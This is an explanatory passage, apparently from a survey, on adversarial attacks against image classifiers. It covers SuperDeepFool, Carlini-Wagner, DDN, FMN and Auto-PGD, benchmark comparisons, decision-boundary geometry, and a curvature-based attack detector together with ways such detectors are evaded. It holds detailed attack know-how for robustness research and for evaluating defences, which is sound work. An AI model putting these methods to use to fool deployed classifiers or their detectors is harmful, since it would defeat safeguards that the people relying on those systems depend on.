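In the example, the gradient at (0, −2.5) is (3, 4), and the projection changes the perturbation to (−1.2, −1.6), which reaches the nearest point on the boundary. In a real network the boundary may curve, so the projected point can fall back into the correct region. SuperDeepFool then runs DeepFool again from that point and repeats both steps until a projected point is misclassified.

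With this correction, the cosines rose to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WRN-28-10. On WRN-28-10, the median perturbation length fell from 0.26 to 0.09, while the number of gradient computations rose only from 14 to 25. If the boundary were flat, a cosine of 0.21 would put the nearest point at about a fifth of DeepFool's distance. SuperDeepFool's perturbations were about a third as long as DeepFool's, so either the boundary curves over that distance or SuperDeepFool missed closer misclassified images.

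Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried alternating the two steps in other proportions. On another CIFAR-10 network, plain DeepFool gave a median of 0.15. Following each DeepFool step with three projections lowered it only to 0.14, while running DeepFool all the way to the boundary before each projection lowered it to 0.10. They suspect that repeated projections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

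### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner took a different approach in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Like the 2013 search, their attack minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and a penalty for not yet having the chosen wrong label $t$, but the penalty uses logits:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

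The inner difference is positive until class $t$ has the highest logit. With the margin $\kappa$ (kappa) set to zero, the penalty stops falling once $t$ ties for the highest logit, so there is no reason to change the image further.

The constant $c$ sets the weight of the label relative to the size of the change. In the linear example, the attack minimises $s^2 + c \max(10 - 5s, 0)$, where $s$ is the length of a perturbation straight towards the boundary. With $c = 0.5$ the minimum is at $s = 1.25$, short of the boundary. With $c = 0.8$ or more, it is at $s = 2$, exactly on the boundary. On real networks, a large $c$ makes the first steps reduce the label term with little regard for distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the perturbations were then larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest $c$ that works,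 using up to 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each.

They compared seven penalties and found that the worst produced perturbations up to three times as long as the best, the logit penalty. Penalties based on the target class's probability did poorly because that probability hardly changes with small changes near the original image. Its average gradient there was about $2^{-20}$, compared with about 1/2 at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ worked for the whole search. By contrast, the target logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, along straight lines from 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images to their adversarial examples.

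Setting $\kappa$ above zero makes the attack continue past the boundary until the wrong class's logit exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$. With two classes, $\kappa = 4.6$ guarantees a confidence of 0.99. With ten classes, the other nine can together hold more of the probability, so the same margin guarantees only 0.92. Guaranteeing 0.99 requires $\kappa$ of about 6.8. Attackers have since used a positive $\kappa$ to evade detectors that catch low-confidence adversarial examples.

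### Adjusting the search as it runs

The search for $c$ makes the Carlini and Wagner attack slow. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, removed the constant by handling the direction and length of the perturbation separately. Their attack, DDN, uses the gradient to update the direction, then rescales the perturbation to the current radius. The radius shrinks for the next iteration if the current image is misclassified and grows otherwise.

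Suppose the radius starts at 1 and changes by 5% each iteration, and the boundary is 2 away in a direction that the attack has already found. After 15 increases the radius is 2.08, just past the boundary. It then alternates between shrinking and growing. Because 0.95 × 1.05 is slightly less than 1, each radius at which the image is misclassified is slightly smaller than the last, and after 30 more iterations the radius is 2.002. In practice the direction improves at the same time. Rony and colleagues reported perturbations comparable to Carlini and Wagner's after as few as 100 iterations, few enough to use the attack in adversarial training.

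The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, returns to DeepFool's linearised boundary. At each iteration it projects both the current image and the original photograph onto the part of that boundary inside the cube of valid images. It then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, which stops the search from drifting away from the photograph. If the result is misclassified, FAB moves part of the way back towards the photograph and continues looking for a closer misclassified image. The projections determine the length of each move, so the user does not have to choose a step size.

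The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends DDN to other norms, including the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all intensities, and the l0 norm, which counts how many intensities changed. FMN also records the smallest successful perturbation so far. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the radius shrinks towards the size of that perturbation after a success and expands after a failure.

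The l0 norm is awkward for gradient attacks because a count does not change smoothly. Sigma-zero, an attack designed for it, replaces the count with

$$\sum_k \frac{\delta_k^2}{\delta_k^2 + \sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is a small positive number. Each term is near 0 for a negligible change and near 1 for a substantial one, so the sum approximates the count but has a usable gradient. Sigma-zero also resets changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image is misclassified, to leave fewer changed intensities, and lowers it when the correct label returns.

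### Which attack finds the closest errors?

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared several of these attacks on two ordinarily trained networks, a WRN-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Each pair of columns gives the median l2 length of the perturbations and the average number of gradient computations per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 gradients | ImageNet length | ImageNet gradients |
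|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 0.21 | 82,667 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 |

All the medians are below the usual l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR images, although ImageNet images have about 49 times as many intensities. On CIFAR-10, the newer attacks find perturbations of similar length, so SuperDeepFool's main advantage there is speed. On a defended MNIST network, an attack called ALMA found slightly smaller perturbations than SuperDeepFool (1.26 compared with 1.37) but needed 1,000 gradients instead of 52. The Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of the images on the same network, so testing with that attack alone would have made the network seem almost impossible to fool.

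These figures come from the inventors of SuperDeepFool. AttackBench is a more independent test, in which Cinà and colleagues allowed every attack the same 2,000 passes through the network per image. They then combined the smallest perturbation any attack found for each image into an ideal attack. An attack's score depends on how quickly it lowers robust accuracy as the allowed perturbation grows, compared with the ideal attack. A score of 100% means it found the smallest known perturbation for every image.

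For the l2 norm on CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD tied for first with 92.9%, and FMN scored 90.8%. Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack that adapts its step size, and Cinà and colleagues ran it at a series of budgets to find the smallest one that worked. DDN also led the l2 ranking on ImageNet. For the l0 norm, sigma-zero scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10, well ahead of FMN's 85.3%, and 99.8% on ImageNet. DeepFool was among the worst, scoring 40.6% in l2 with one implementation and 32.3% with another. It stops at the first misclassified image it finds, so it cannot use the remaining passes to look for a closer one.

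DDN's first place seems to conflict with the table above, where FAB and FMN found smaller perturbations. The two comparisons used different networks and settings, and Cinà and colleagues found that the implementation alone can greatly change the result. Auto-PGD's l1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% with the original code to about 26% with another library's version, which restarted the search more often and ran out of passes. Small differences between the leading attacks therefore mean little. More consistently, none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

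Different minimum-norm attacks do well on different images, so Scionis and colleagues looked for the combinations that work best. They selected combinations using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. Sigma-zero received most of the passes in the l0 combination. DDN was available for l2, but the selection procedure never chose it, which suggests that it added little to the other attacks, not that it was weak. The candidates did not include DeepFool, SuperDeepFool or FAB, so the comparison does not show how those three rank.

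With 12,000 passes per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole range of budgets on 12 of the 13 test networks in l2 and on 10 in l-infinity. At the standard l-infinity budget alone, AutoAttack led by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Minimum-norm attacks can still compete at a fixed budget. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) reports that, within the same l1 budget, FMN fooled more images than Auto-PGD on both ImageNet networks but fewer on all four CIFAR networks.

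An attack that searches for the nearest error to each test image gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget from a single run. This is useful because the order of two defences can depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of l2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. The measured distances are upper bounds, since a better attack might find a closer error.

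### From the nearest error to a confident one

Two classes tie at the boundary, so a system with any confidence threshold above 0.5 will reject an image that lies exactly on it. DeepFool's extra 2% hardly changes this. In the linear example, it moves the image 0.04 past the boundary, where the wrong class leads by 0.2 and has a confidence of 0.55.

An attacker who wants the system to accept the wrong answer has to go farther. In a two-class model, the wrong class has confidence $p$ when it leads by $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. If $F$ is locally linear, continuing in the same direction increases this lead by $|\nabla F|$ per unit of distance. The extra distance beyond the boundary is therefore

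$$d_p = \frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{|\nabla F|}.$$

For 99% confidence in the example, this is $\ln(99)/5$, or about 0.92, so the whole perturbation has length 2.92 instead of 2. In the last column of the table, all the logits are ten times as large, which makes the gradient ten times as steep but leaves the boundary at distance 2.

| Confidence in the wrong class | Extra distance, $\lvert\nabla F\rvert = 5$ | Extra distance, $\lvert\nabla F\rvert = 50$ |
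|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.044 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.092 |
| 99.9% | 1.38 | 0.138 |

Confident errors therefore lie close to the boundary when logits are steep. Raising the confidence threshold from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.46 to the distance in the first case and 0.046 in the second.

The formula is approximate because it assumes that the slope stays the same beyond the boundary, whereas Carlini and Wagner's near-straight lines ran only as far as the adversarial examples. The boundary's curvature, which other researchers have measured at points found by DeepFool, also affects how far a straight path remains the best one. With more than two classes, the wrong class may need a larger lead, as it does for $\kappa$.

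Dividing the extra distance by the distance to the boundary, $F(x)/|\nabla F|$, gives the relative cost of a confident error:

$$\frac{d_p}{F(x)/|\nabla F|} = \frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{F(x)}.$$

The slope cancels, so for a given confidence threshold, the percentage increase in the perturbation's length depends only on the logit gap on the original photograph. With a gap of 10, reaching 99% confidence takes a perturbation 46% longer than one that just reaches the boundary. With a gap of 100, the increase is less than 5%. In this model, the more confident the network is about the original photograph, the smaller the percentage increase needed to turn the nearest error into a confident one.

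## The shape of the boundary around ordinary photographs

A minimum-norm attack finds the nearest point it can reach on the decision boundary from a photograph. This one point does not show whether the misclassified region is a small pocket or part of a large region, or whether the boundary is just as close in other directions. Answering these questions requires measurements at many points around each photograph.

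### Are decision regions connected?

Fawzi and colleagues asked whether a network gives each class one large region or many separate pieces. A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path that stays inside it. Their algorithm first tries the straight line between two images with the same label. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm takes the midpoint and, if its label differs, makes the smallest change that gives it the shared label. It then repeats the procedure between the midpoint and each of the two images. It stops when every point it checks along the path has the shared label.

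They ran the algorithm on CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, with 1,000 pairs of images in each of three scenarios. In the first, both images were ordinary photographs. In the second, one was a photograph of something else, altered until CaffeNet gave it the same label as the other image. In the third, one was random static, altered in the same way. The algorithm found a path for every pair in all three scenarios.

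The second scenario is the most informative because, if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, no path of images labelled "ostrich" would connect a mislabelled bus to an ordinary photograph with the same label. However, the algorithm checks only sampled points, so it could miss a thin strip of another class, and it does not keep the path inside the cube of valid images. A run of 1,000 successes is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

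The regions are connected but not convex, so a straight line between two points in a region can pass outside it. When Fawzi and colleagues mixed two images from the same region in random proportions, the mixture stayed in the region about 80% of the time. Mixtures of five or more usually fell outside it.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

To measure how the boundary bends, Fawzi and colleagues found the nearest boundary point $z$ to each photograph with DeepFool. The curvature at $z$ in a direction $v$ along the boundary is

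$$\kappa(z, v) = \frac{v^T H v}{|v|^2 \, |\nabla F(z)|},$$

where $F$ is the difference between two logits and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. For a circular boundary of radius $R$, take $F = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - R^2$. The second derivative is 2 in every direction and the gradient has length $2R$, so the curvature is $1/R$. A circle of radius 2 has a curvature of 0.5, and a flat boundary has a curvature of 0.

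Multiplying all logits by ten multiplies both $H$ and the gradient by ten, so the curvature stays the same. The confidence therefore determines neither the curvature nor the distance to the boundary.

In a space of 3,072 dimensions, each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures, measured along mutually perpendicular directions on the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues computed them near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks, LeNet and NiN. Most were close to zero, but the boundary was strongly curved in a few directions, more often negatively than positively.

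Many of the curved directions were the same for different photographs. Fawzi and colleagues combined the directions in which the boundary curved most near 100 training images, and found that the boundary near new images was also unusually curved in the combined directions. The leading directions look like small striped patches when drawn as pictures. Noise confined to the first 200 combined directions changed far more of LeNet's labels than equally strong noise in the remaining directions.

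The table shows how much of a change's length lies in those 200 directions.

| Type of change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Slight shift of the picture | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| DeepFool perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The figure for random noise matches the value expected by chance, $\sqrt{200/3072} \approx 0.255$. Squaring the ratios gives the share of squared length that lies in the shared directions, which is 41% for DeepFool perturbations on LeNet and 36% on NiN, compared with about 6.5% for noise. The perturbations are therefore heavily concentrated in these directions, but more than half of their squared length lies elsewhere. The low figures for the difference between two images mean that moving from one photograph towards another mostly avoids the sensitive directions. This fits the finding that straight lines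 between images of the same class usually stay in that class's region.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues caution that although curvature and vulnerability are correlated in neural networks, a curved boundary is not necessarily easier to attack than a flat one, because vulnerability depends on how far away the boundary is. They also connect the shared curved directions to universal adversarial perturbations, single fixed changes that fool a network on most images. Most of the energy of such a perturbation lies in those directions.

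### Detecting an attack from the curvature

The sign of the boundary's curvature depends on which side the image is on, because a bulge seen from one side is a hollow from the other. Fawzi and colleagues used this to detect attacks. The average curvature is usually negative when measured from an ordinary photograph and positive when measured from an image that DeepFool has just pushed across the boundary. On LeNet and NiN, the sign was as expected for 93–97% of points, although the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which sign belongs to which kind of image.

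Computing every principal curvature is too slow for ImageNet networks, so the detector averages the curvature over random directions and over the boundaries with all other classes, using derivatives at the image itself. With the best threshold, it was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet. It also correctly identified the original labels of 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19, another ImageNet network.

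The detector's accuracy fell when Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations two or five times as long. This is a serious weakness for catching confident errors. If the logit gap changes linearly, doubling a perturbation that just reaches the boundary gives the wrong class the same lead that the right class had on the original photograph. The detector therefore works best on low-confidence images barely past the boundary, which a confidence threshold would reject anyway.

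All of these tests used DeepFool, which does not account for the detector. Fawzi and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack, which would look for a wrong label and normal-looking curvature at the same time. The 95% therefore does not show how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it.

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, looked at a wider neighbourhood around the image. Their attack, OptMargin, produces adversarial examples that keep their wrong label under further small changes, so it defeated a defence that examines only a small ball around the image. But the distances to the boundary, measured in many directions, and the classes on the other side still differed from those around ordinary images. He, Li and Song tested only a few attacks and expected their findings to motivate more evasive ones.

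### Fifty directions to the boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured in how many directions a small change to an image causes an error. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, up to a total of 50. They tested two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each trained once in the ordinary way and once adversarially with an l2 budget of 0.5.

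The table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which a direction reached the boundary within a given l2 distance. The counts follow from accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for ResNet-50.

| Training | Distance | 1st direction | 5th direction | 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 92 | 89 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
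| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 85 | 81 |

For 89 of the 100 images, even the tenth direction reached the ordinary network's boundary within 0.25. A single flat boundary could hardly produce this. If a flat boundary is at distance $d$, perpendicular directions that reach it at distances $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots$ must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{\ell_1^2} + \frac{1}{\ell_2^2} + \dots \le \frac{1}{d^2}.$$

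With ten directions of length 0.25 or less, the nearest point would therefore have to be at most $0.25/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.08, away. Yet for 54 images the search found no error within 0.1, and at least 43 of these had ten directions within 0.25. Unless the search missed much closer errors, the boundary near those images must bend, or boundaries with several classes must come close in different directions. The boundary could still be flat in most directions, because even 50 directions are very few out of 3,072.

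Paiton and colleagues also measured how far away the boundary is between the directions they had found. Suppose that the boundary is at distance 1 from an image along two perpendicular directions. If a straight line joins the two boundary points, the boundary is 0.71 away in the direction halfway between them. If a circular arc centered on the image joins them, the distance is 1. If each point is the tip of a narrow spike, the halfway direction may miss both spikes and reach the boundary much farther away. For each image, they sampled 100 random combinations of the directions and searched along each one for the boundary. As they included more directions, the distance grew smoothly, fastest over the first few, and less than in proportion to their number. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between the directions than along them.

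These averages leave out every boundary point outside the cube of valid images. The remaining points covered at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. A longer move is more likely to leave the cube, so the omitted points are probably farther away. Leaving them out may account for some of the apparent smoothness.

The search is also greedy, fixing each direction before looking for the next. A different set of 50 directions might reach the boundary sooner, so the measured distances are upper bounds. This does not weaken the claim that the boundary is close, but the distances grow with dimension partly because of the search method. The search stopped at 50 directions to limit computation, so there could be more close directions.

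The sample is small, with 100 images and one training run per CIFAR-10 network. Paiton and colleagues describe their MNIST results as largely consistent, but the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the MNIST digits. On the ordinary MNIST network, with only six directions, 90% of random combinations met the boundary outside the valid pixel range. Large subspaces of nearby errors may therefore depend on the type of image, since most MNIST pixels are already close to pure black or white.

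### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training moved the boundary much farther from the photographs, as the table shows. It also made the distances more even between the directions found by the search and the random combinations. The architecture had a much smaller effect than the training method.

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues used 50 of the images and ten boundary points for each. They trained versions of ResNet-50 with a smooth activation function, because a ReLU network consists of flat pieces and has no useful second derivatives. They derived a new formula for curvature and compared it with earlier ones on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal one divided by the radius.

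On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, the new formula was exact up to rounding. A formula used by Poole and colleagues had an average error of 0.1. Adding one false zero to nine correct values would produce this error, which would be negligible in 3,072 dimensions. Another formula, which matches the one Fawzi and colleagues printed, had an average error of about 150. It does not scale the gradient to length 1. If the 2017 code also omitted this step, the curvature values from that study are unreliable, although Paiton and colleagues allow that the earlier calculations may have been correct in practice.

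The main findings of 2017 also hold with the new formula. Ordinarily trained networks again had mostly negative average curvature near test images, and the boundary was much more curved in the directions found by the search than in random ones.

Adversarial training flattened the boundary more at points close to an image than at points between two test images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that flatness itself contributes to robustness, since training methods that penalise curvature directly can make a network about as robust as adversarial training does.

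Adversarial training also changed which classes lie nearby. Paiton and colleagues measured the mix of wrong labels around each image by its entropy, which is zero if all the wrong labels are the same and rises as they become more varied. On ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes (from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, for example) and lowered it for birds and ships. On the larger WideResNet-70-16, it raised the entropy for only six classes. The entropy for cats rose from 1.56 to 1.97 on ResNet-50 but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 on WideResNet-70-16. These results come from ten images per class, so they are weak evidence of a general effect.

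### Pockets, protrusions and dimples

Paiton and colleagues argue that their results refute the 2013 idea of isolated pockets. Their measurements, together with the paths on CaffeNet, do make isolation unlikely. But the pocket idea still seems right that these errors are almost never found by chance. A random perturbation puts only about 13% of its length into a 50-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space. The errors can therefore fill a large continuous region and still be absent from any ordinary test set.

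Paiton and colleagues also reject a proposal by Yu and colleagues (2019) that adversarial examples come from sharp spikes in the boundary. If such spikes were typical, random combinations of the 50 directions would mostly miss them and go much farther before reaching an error. This happened only occasionally among the directions they could measure. Because they left out so many directions, spikes could be more common than the averages suggest.

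Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a different model of the boundary, based on the observation that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. If the manifold were a flat tabletop with photographs of cats and guacamole scattered over it, the decision boundary in their model would be like a sheet lying almost flat against the table, rather than a wall between the two groups. Shallow dimples would take the sheet just below each cat and just above each guacamole.

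According to Shamir and colleagues, training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary first moves close to the manifold, usually quickly, and then slowly forms dimples that put each training image on its correct side. The network also develops large gradients perpendicular to the manifold, because these let it separate the classes with only shallow dimples.

Suppose the sheet is 0.02 below a cat and the nearest guacamole is 1 away across the table. An attacker can reach the boundary by moving the cat down 0.02. If the logit gap between "cat" and "guacamole" starts at 10, it falls to zero over that distance, a rate of 500 per unit. Moving down another 0.02 makes the network as confident in "guacamole" as it was in "cat", although the picture is no closer to any real guacamole. The model therefore explains why adversarial perturbations are small and look like noise, and why the network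 can be so confident in its errors.

The dimpled picture also offers an explanation for a strange experimental result. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trained a network only on adversarial examples with their wrong labels, such as slightly altered cats labelled as other things, and it still classified many ordinary test images correctly. In the dimpled picture, the attack has shifted every cat below the original sheet and every guacamole above it. A new boundary that separates these shifted images by their wrong labels ends up almost where the old one was.

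The measurements support some of the dimpled manifold model. The small overlap between image differences and the sensitive directions is consistent with errors lying off the manifold. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track the distance to the boundary throughout training on three small-image datasets, and found that the boundary moved closer to both training and test images. The timing fits less well. The model predicts that the boundary approaches the images quickly and that dimples then move it to the correct side of each image, but the average distance jumped up during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and then declined, even late in training.

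Two of the results from 2026 also fit the dimpled model poorly. A single smooth sheet has only one steepest direction at each point, and Shamir and colleagues suggest that the steepest directions for boundaries with different classes are roughly perpendicular. With ten classes, that accounts for at most nine directions around a photograph, but Paiton and colleagues found 50. Shamir and colleagues also argue that adversarial training deepens the dimples and makes the boundary turn more sharply, while Paiton and colleagues measured a flatter boundary. The sharp turns might lie between the images, away from the points where Paiton and colleagues measured curvature.

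It is difficult to test directly whether adversarial examples lie off the manifold. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) points out that even different lenses and compression methods change images in ways that make it hard to say what is on the manifold. The paper proposes using artificial images of squiggles instead, because their creators know exactly which images the generating process can produce. It also notes that defences based on the off-manifold idea have a poor record. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) searched for adversarial examples along two approximations of the manifold and found that these attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. If the approximations are good, leaving the manifold cannot be the whole explanation. Theorists have still continued to develop the off-manifold idea. *Adversarial Vulnerability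 as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) cites two proofs from 2024 that relate vulnerability to the gap between the manifold's dimension and the dimension of the whole space.

### Boundary susceptibility

The experiments measure the boundary around individual photographs. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, instead studied how much of the whole data distribution lies near a boundary. For a classifier $f$ and an attack radius $r$, they define the boundary susceptibility probability

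$$B_r(f) = P\{\text{some } x' \text{ within } r \text{ of } X \text{ has } f(x') \neq f(X)\}.$$

A randomly drawn input $X$ may have a point with a different label within the allowed perturbation distance. The probability of this depends on the decision regions and on where the inputs lie, but not on the classifier's confidence.

Their first theorem relates susceptibility to the error rate under attack. Let $E_0$ be the classifier's excess error without an attack, compared with the best possible classifier, and let $E_r$ be its error under attack minus the same benchmark. Write $S = E_0 + B_r$ for the sum of the ordinary excess error and the susceptibility. Then, for every classifier and every distribution, the excess error under attack is at least half of this sum and at most the whole of it:

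$$\frac{S}{2} \le E_r \le S.$$

For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all belong to the same class, but the classifier mislabels ten well-separated intervals, each 0.001 wide. It then mislabels 1% of ordinary inputs. With an attack radius of 0.03, each interval affects a stretch 0.061 wide, so the susceptibility and the error rate under attack are both 61%. The theorem's bounds on that error rate are 31% and 62%. A single mislabeled interval 0.01 wide would cause the same 1% of ordinary errors but only 7% under attack. The error rate under attack here depends much more on the number of boundaries than on the total width of the mislabeled regions.

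Removing the slivers does not reduce accuracy in this example because they are mistakes. In harder problems, the other label really is more likely in some small regions. Ignoring such a region causes extra errors on ordinary inputs, while including it adds boundaries that an attacker can use. Zhang and colleagues proved that this tradeoff is partly unavoidable in the worst case, even for someone who knows the data distribution exactly.

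They also derived the best achievable rates for nonparametric classifiers, which do not assume a fixed formula for the boundary. The extra error an attack causes depends on the direction in which the class probability varies least smoothly, and extra smoothness in other directions does not improve its rate. In one of their examples, with one input dimension, $n$ training examples and an attack radius of $n^{-1/2}$, the best worst-case excess error under attack shrinks like $n^{-3/8}$. If the classifier must also achieve the best rate on ordinary inputs, its excess error under attack shrinks only like $n^{-1/3}$. Accuracy and robustness therefore conflict in this setting, but the ratio between the two errors grows very slowly, as $n^{1/24}$, and is about 1.8 for a million examples (ignoring constant factors).

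The two-sided bound applies to any two-class classifier, including a neural network. The rates need stronger assumptions, including that the data density stays above some positive level throughout the input cube. Photographs badly violate the density assumption if they lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on data with at most three input features. They leave open whether boundary susceptibility helps explain why neural networks are more sensitive in some directions than in others.

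## Searching within a fixed budget: how Auto-PGD sets its step size

Robust accuracy depends on whether an error exists anywhere within the perturbation budget. The standard way to look for one is projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues built into adversarial training. For the l-infinity norm, each iteration computes

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\big(x^{(k)} + \eta \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y))\big).$$

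The step size $\eta$ is how far each intensity moves in each step. The projection $P_S$ returns the image to the allowed set $S$ by clipping every intensity that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value or has left the range from 0 to 1. The search starts at the photograph or at a random point in $S$. A single step from the photograph with $\eta = \varepsilon$ is the fast gradient sign method. PGD takes many steps, usually smaller, all with the same $\eta$.

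### One step size, two ways to fail

Suppose an image has only two intensities, and let $(u, v)$ be the changes to them. The budget is 1, so both changes must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is highest at (0.75, 0.3) and falls with distance from that point. The network misclassifies the image only when $(u, v)$ is within 0.1 of that point.

With a step size of 0.5, PGD moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Now $u$ is too low and $v$ is too high, so the next step leads to (1, 0). There $u$ is too high and $v$ is too low, so PGD goes back to (0.5, 0.5). It keeps alternating between these two points and never gets closer to the peak than 0.32.

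With a step size of 0.01, PGD moves in the right direction but slowly. After 50 iterations it has reached only (0.5, 0.3), still 0.25 from the peak, and it would need about 65 to find the error. A better strategy is to take the large step first and then halve it. From (0.5, 0.5), a step of 0.25 leads to (0.75, 0.25), which the network misclassifies.

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that fixed-step PGD also often starts to cycle on real networks when no input within the budget is misclassified. They suggest that the loss keeps rising towards a point outside the allowed box. If the peak in the example were at (1.2, 0.3), $u$ would stay at its limit of 1 while $v$ alternated between 0 and 0.5. Doldo and colleagues saw cycles only on the surface of the box, and in high dimensions almost all of the box's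 volume lies near its surface.

Without momentum or fresh randomness, PGD's next step depends only on the current image, so if it returns to an earlier image, it will repeat the same path. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack as soon as this happens, which gives the same robust accuracy with up to 96% less computation.

### The Auto-PGD algorithm

Croce and Hein identified three weaknesses in PGD. First, a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence, even on convex problems, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen. Second, PGD does not adapt to the number of iterations available. Its loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, so a long attack may be hardly stronger than a short one. Third, PGD does not track whether the loss is still rising, so it continues unchanged when the loss stops improving.

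Auto-PGD leaves the user only the number of iterations to choose. Its first step size is $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed box. From any starting point in the box, a sign step of this length moves every intensity to or past one of its limits, so projection leaves the image at a corner.

From the second step on, Auto-PGD adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. It first computes an ordinary PGD step $z$, then combines it with the last change:

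$$z^{(k+1)} = P_S\big(x^{(k)} + \eta \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y))\big),$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big).$$

In the example, the first step of length 2 takes the image from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both changes are now too large, so an ordinary PGD step would go to the opposite corner, (−1, −1), and the next would return to (1, 1). With momentum, each coordinate becomes 1 − 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = −0.25, so the image lands near the middle of the box.

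Auto-PGD keeps a record of the image with the highest loss so far. At certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size, and it does so if either of these conditions holds:

1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step, Auto-PGD restarts from the best image it has found. A shorter step makes the search more local, so it makes sense to search near the most promising point.

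The checkpoints are fixed fractions $p_j$ of the total number of iterations, rounded up to whole iterations. They start with $p_0 = 0$ and $p_1 = 0.22$ and continue with

$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06).$$

Each interval between checkpoints is shorter than the one before by 0.03 of the total iterations, down to a minimum of 0.06. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first checkpoint is at iteration 6 in a 25-iteration attack and at iteration 220 in a 1,000-iteration attack. A longer attack therefore spends more iterations exploring with large steps before it settles on one area.

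The table follows an invented run at the usual budget of 8/255. The step size starts at 16/255.

| Checkpoint | Iterations since the last | Rises in loss needed | Rises in loss | New highest loss? | Next step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 9 | Yes | 8/255 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 12 | Yes | 4/255 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 13 | Yes | 4/255 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 10 | No | 2/255 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 9 | Yes | 2/255 |
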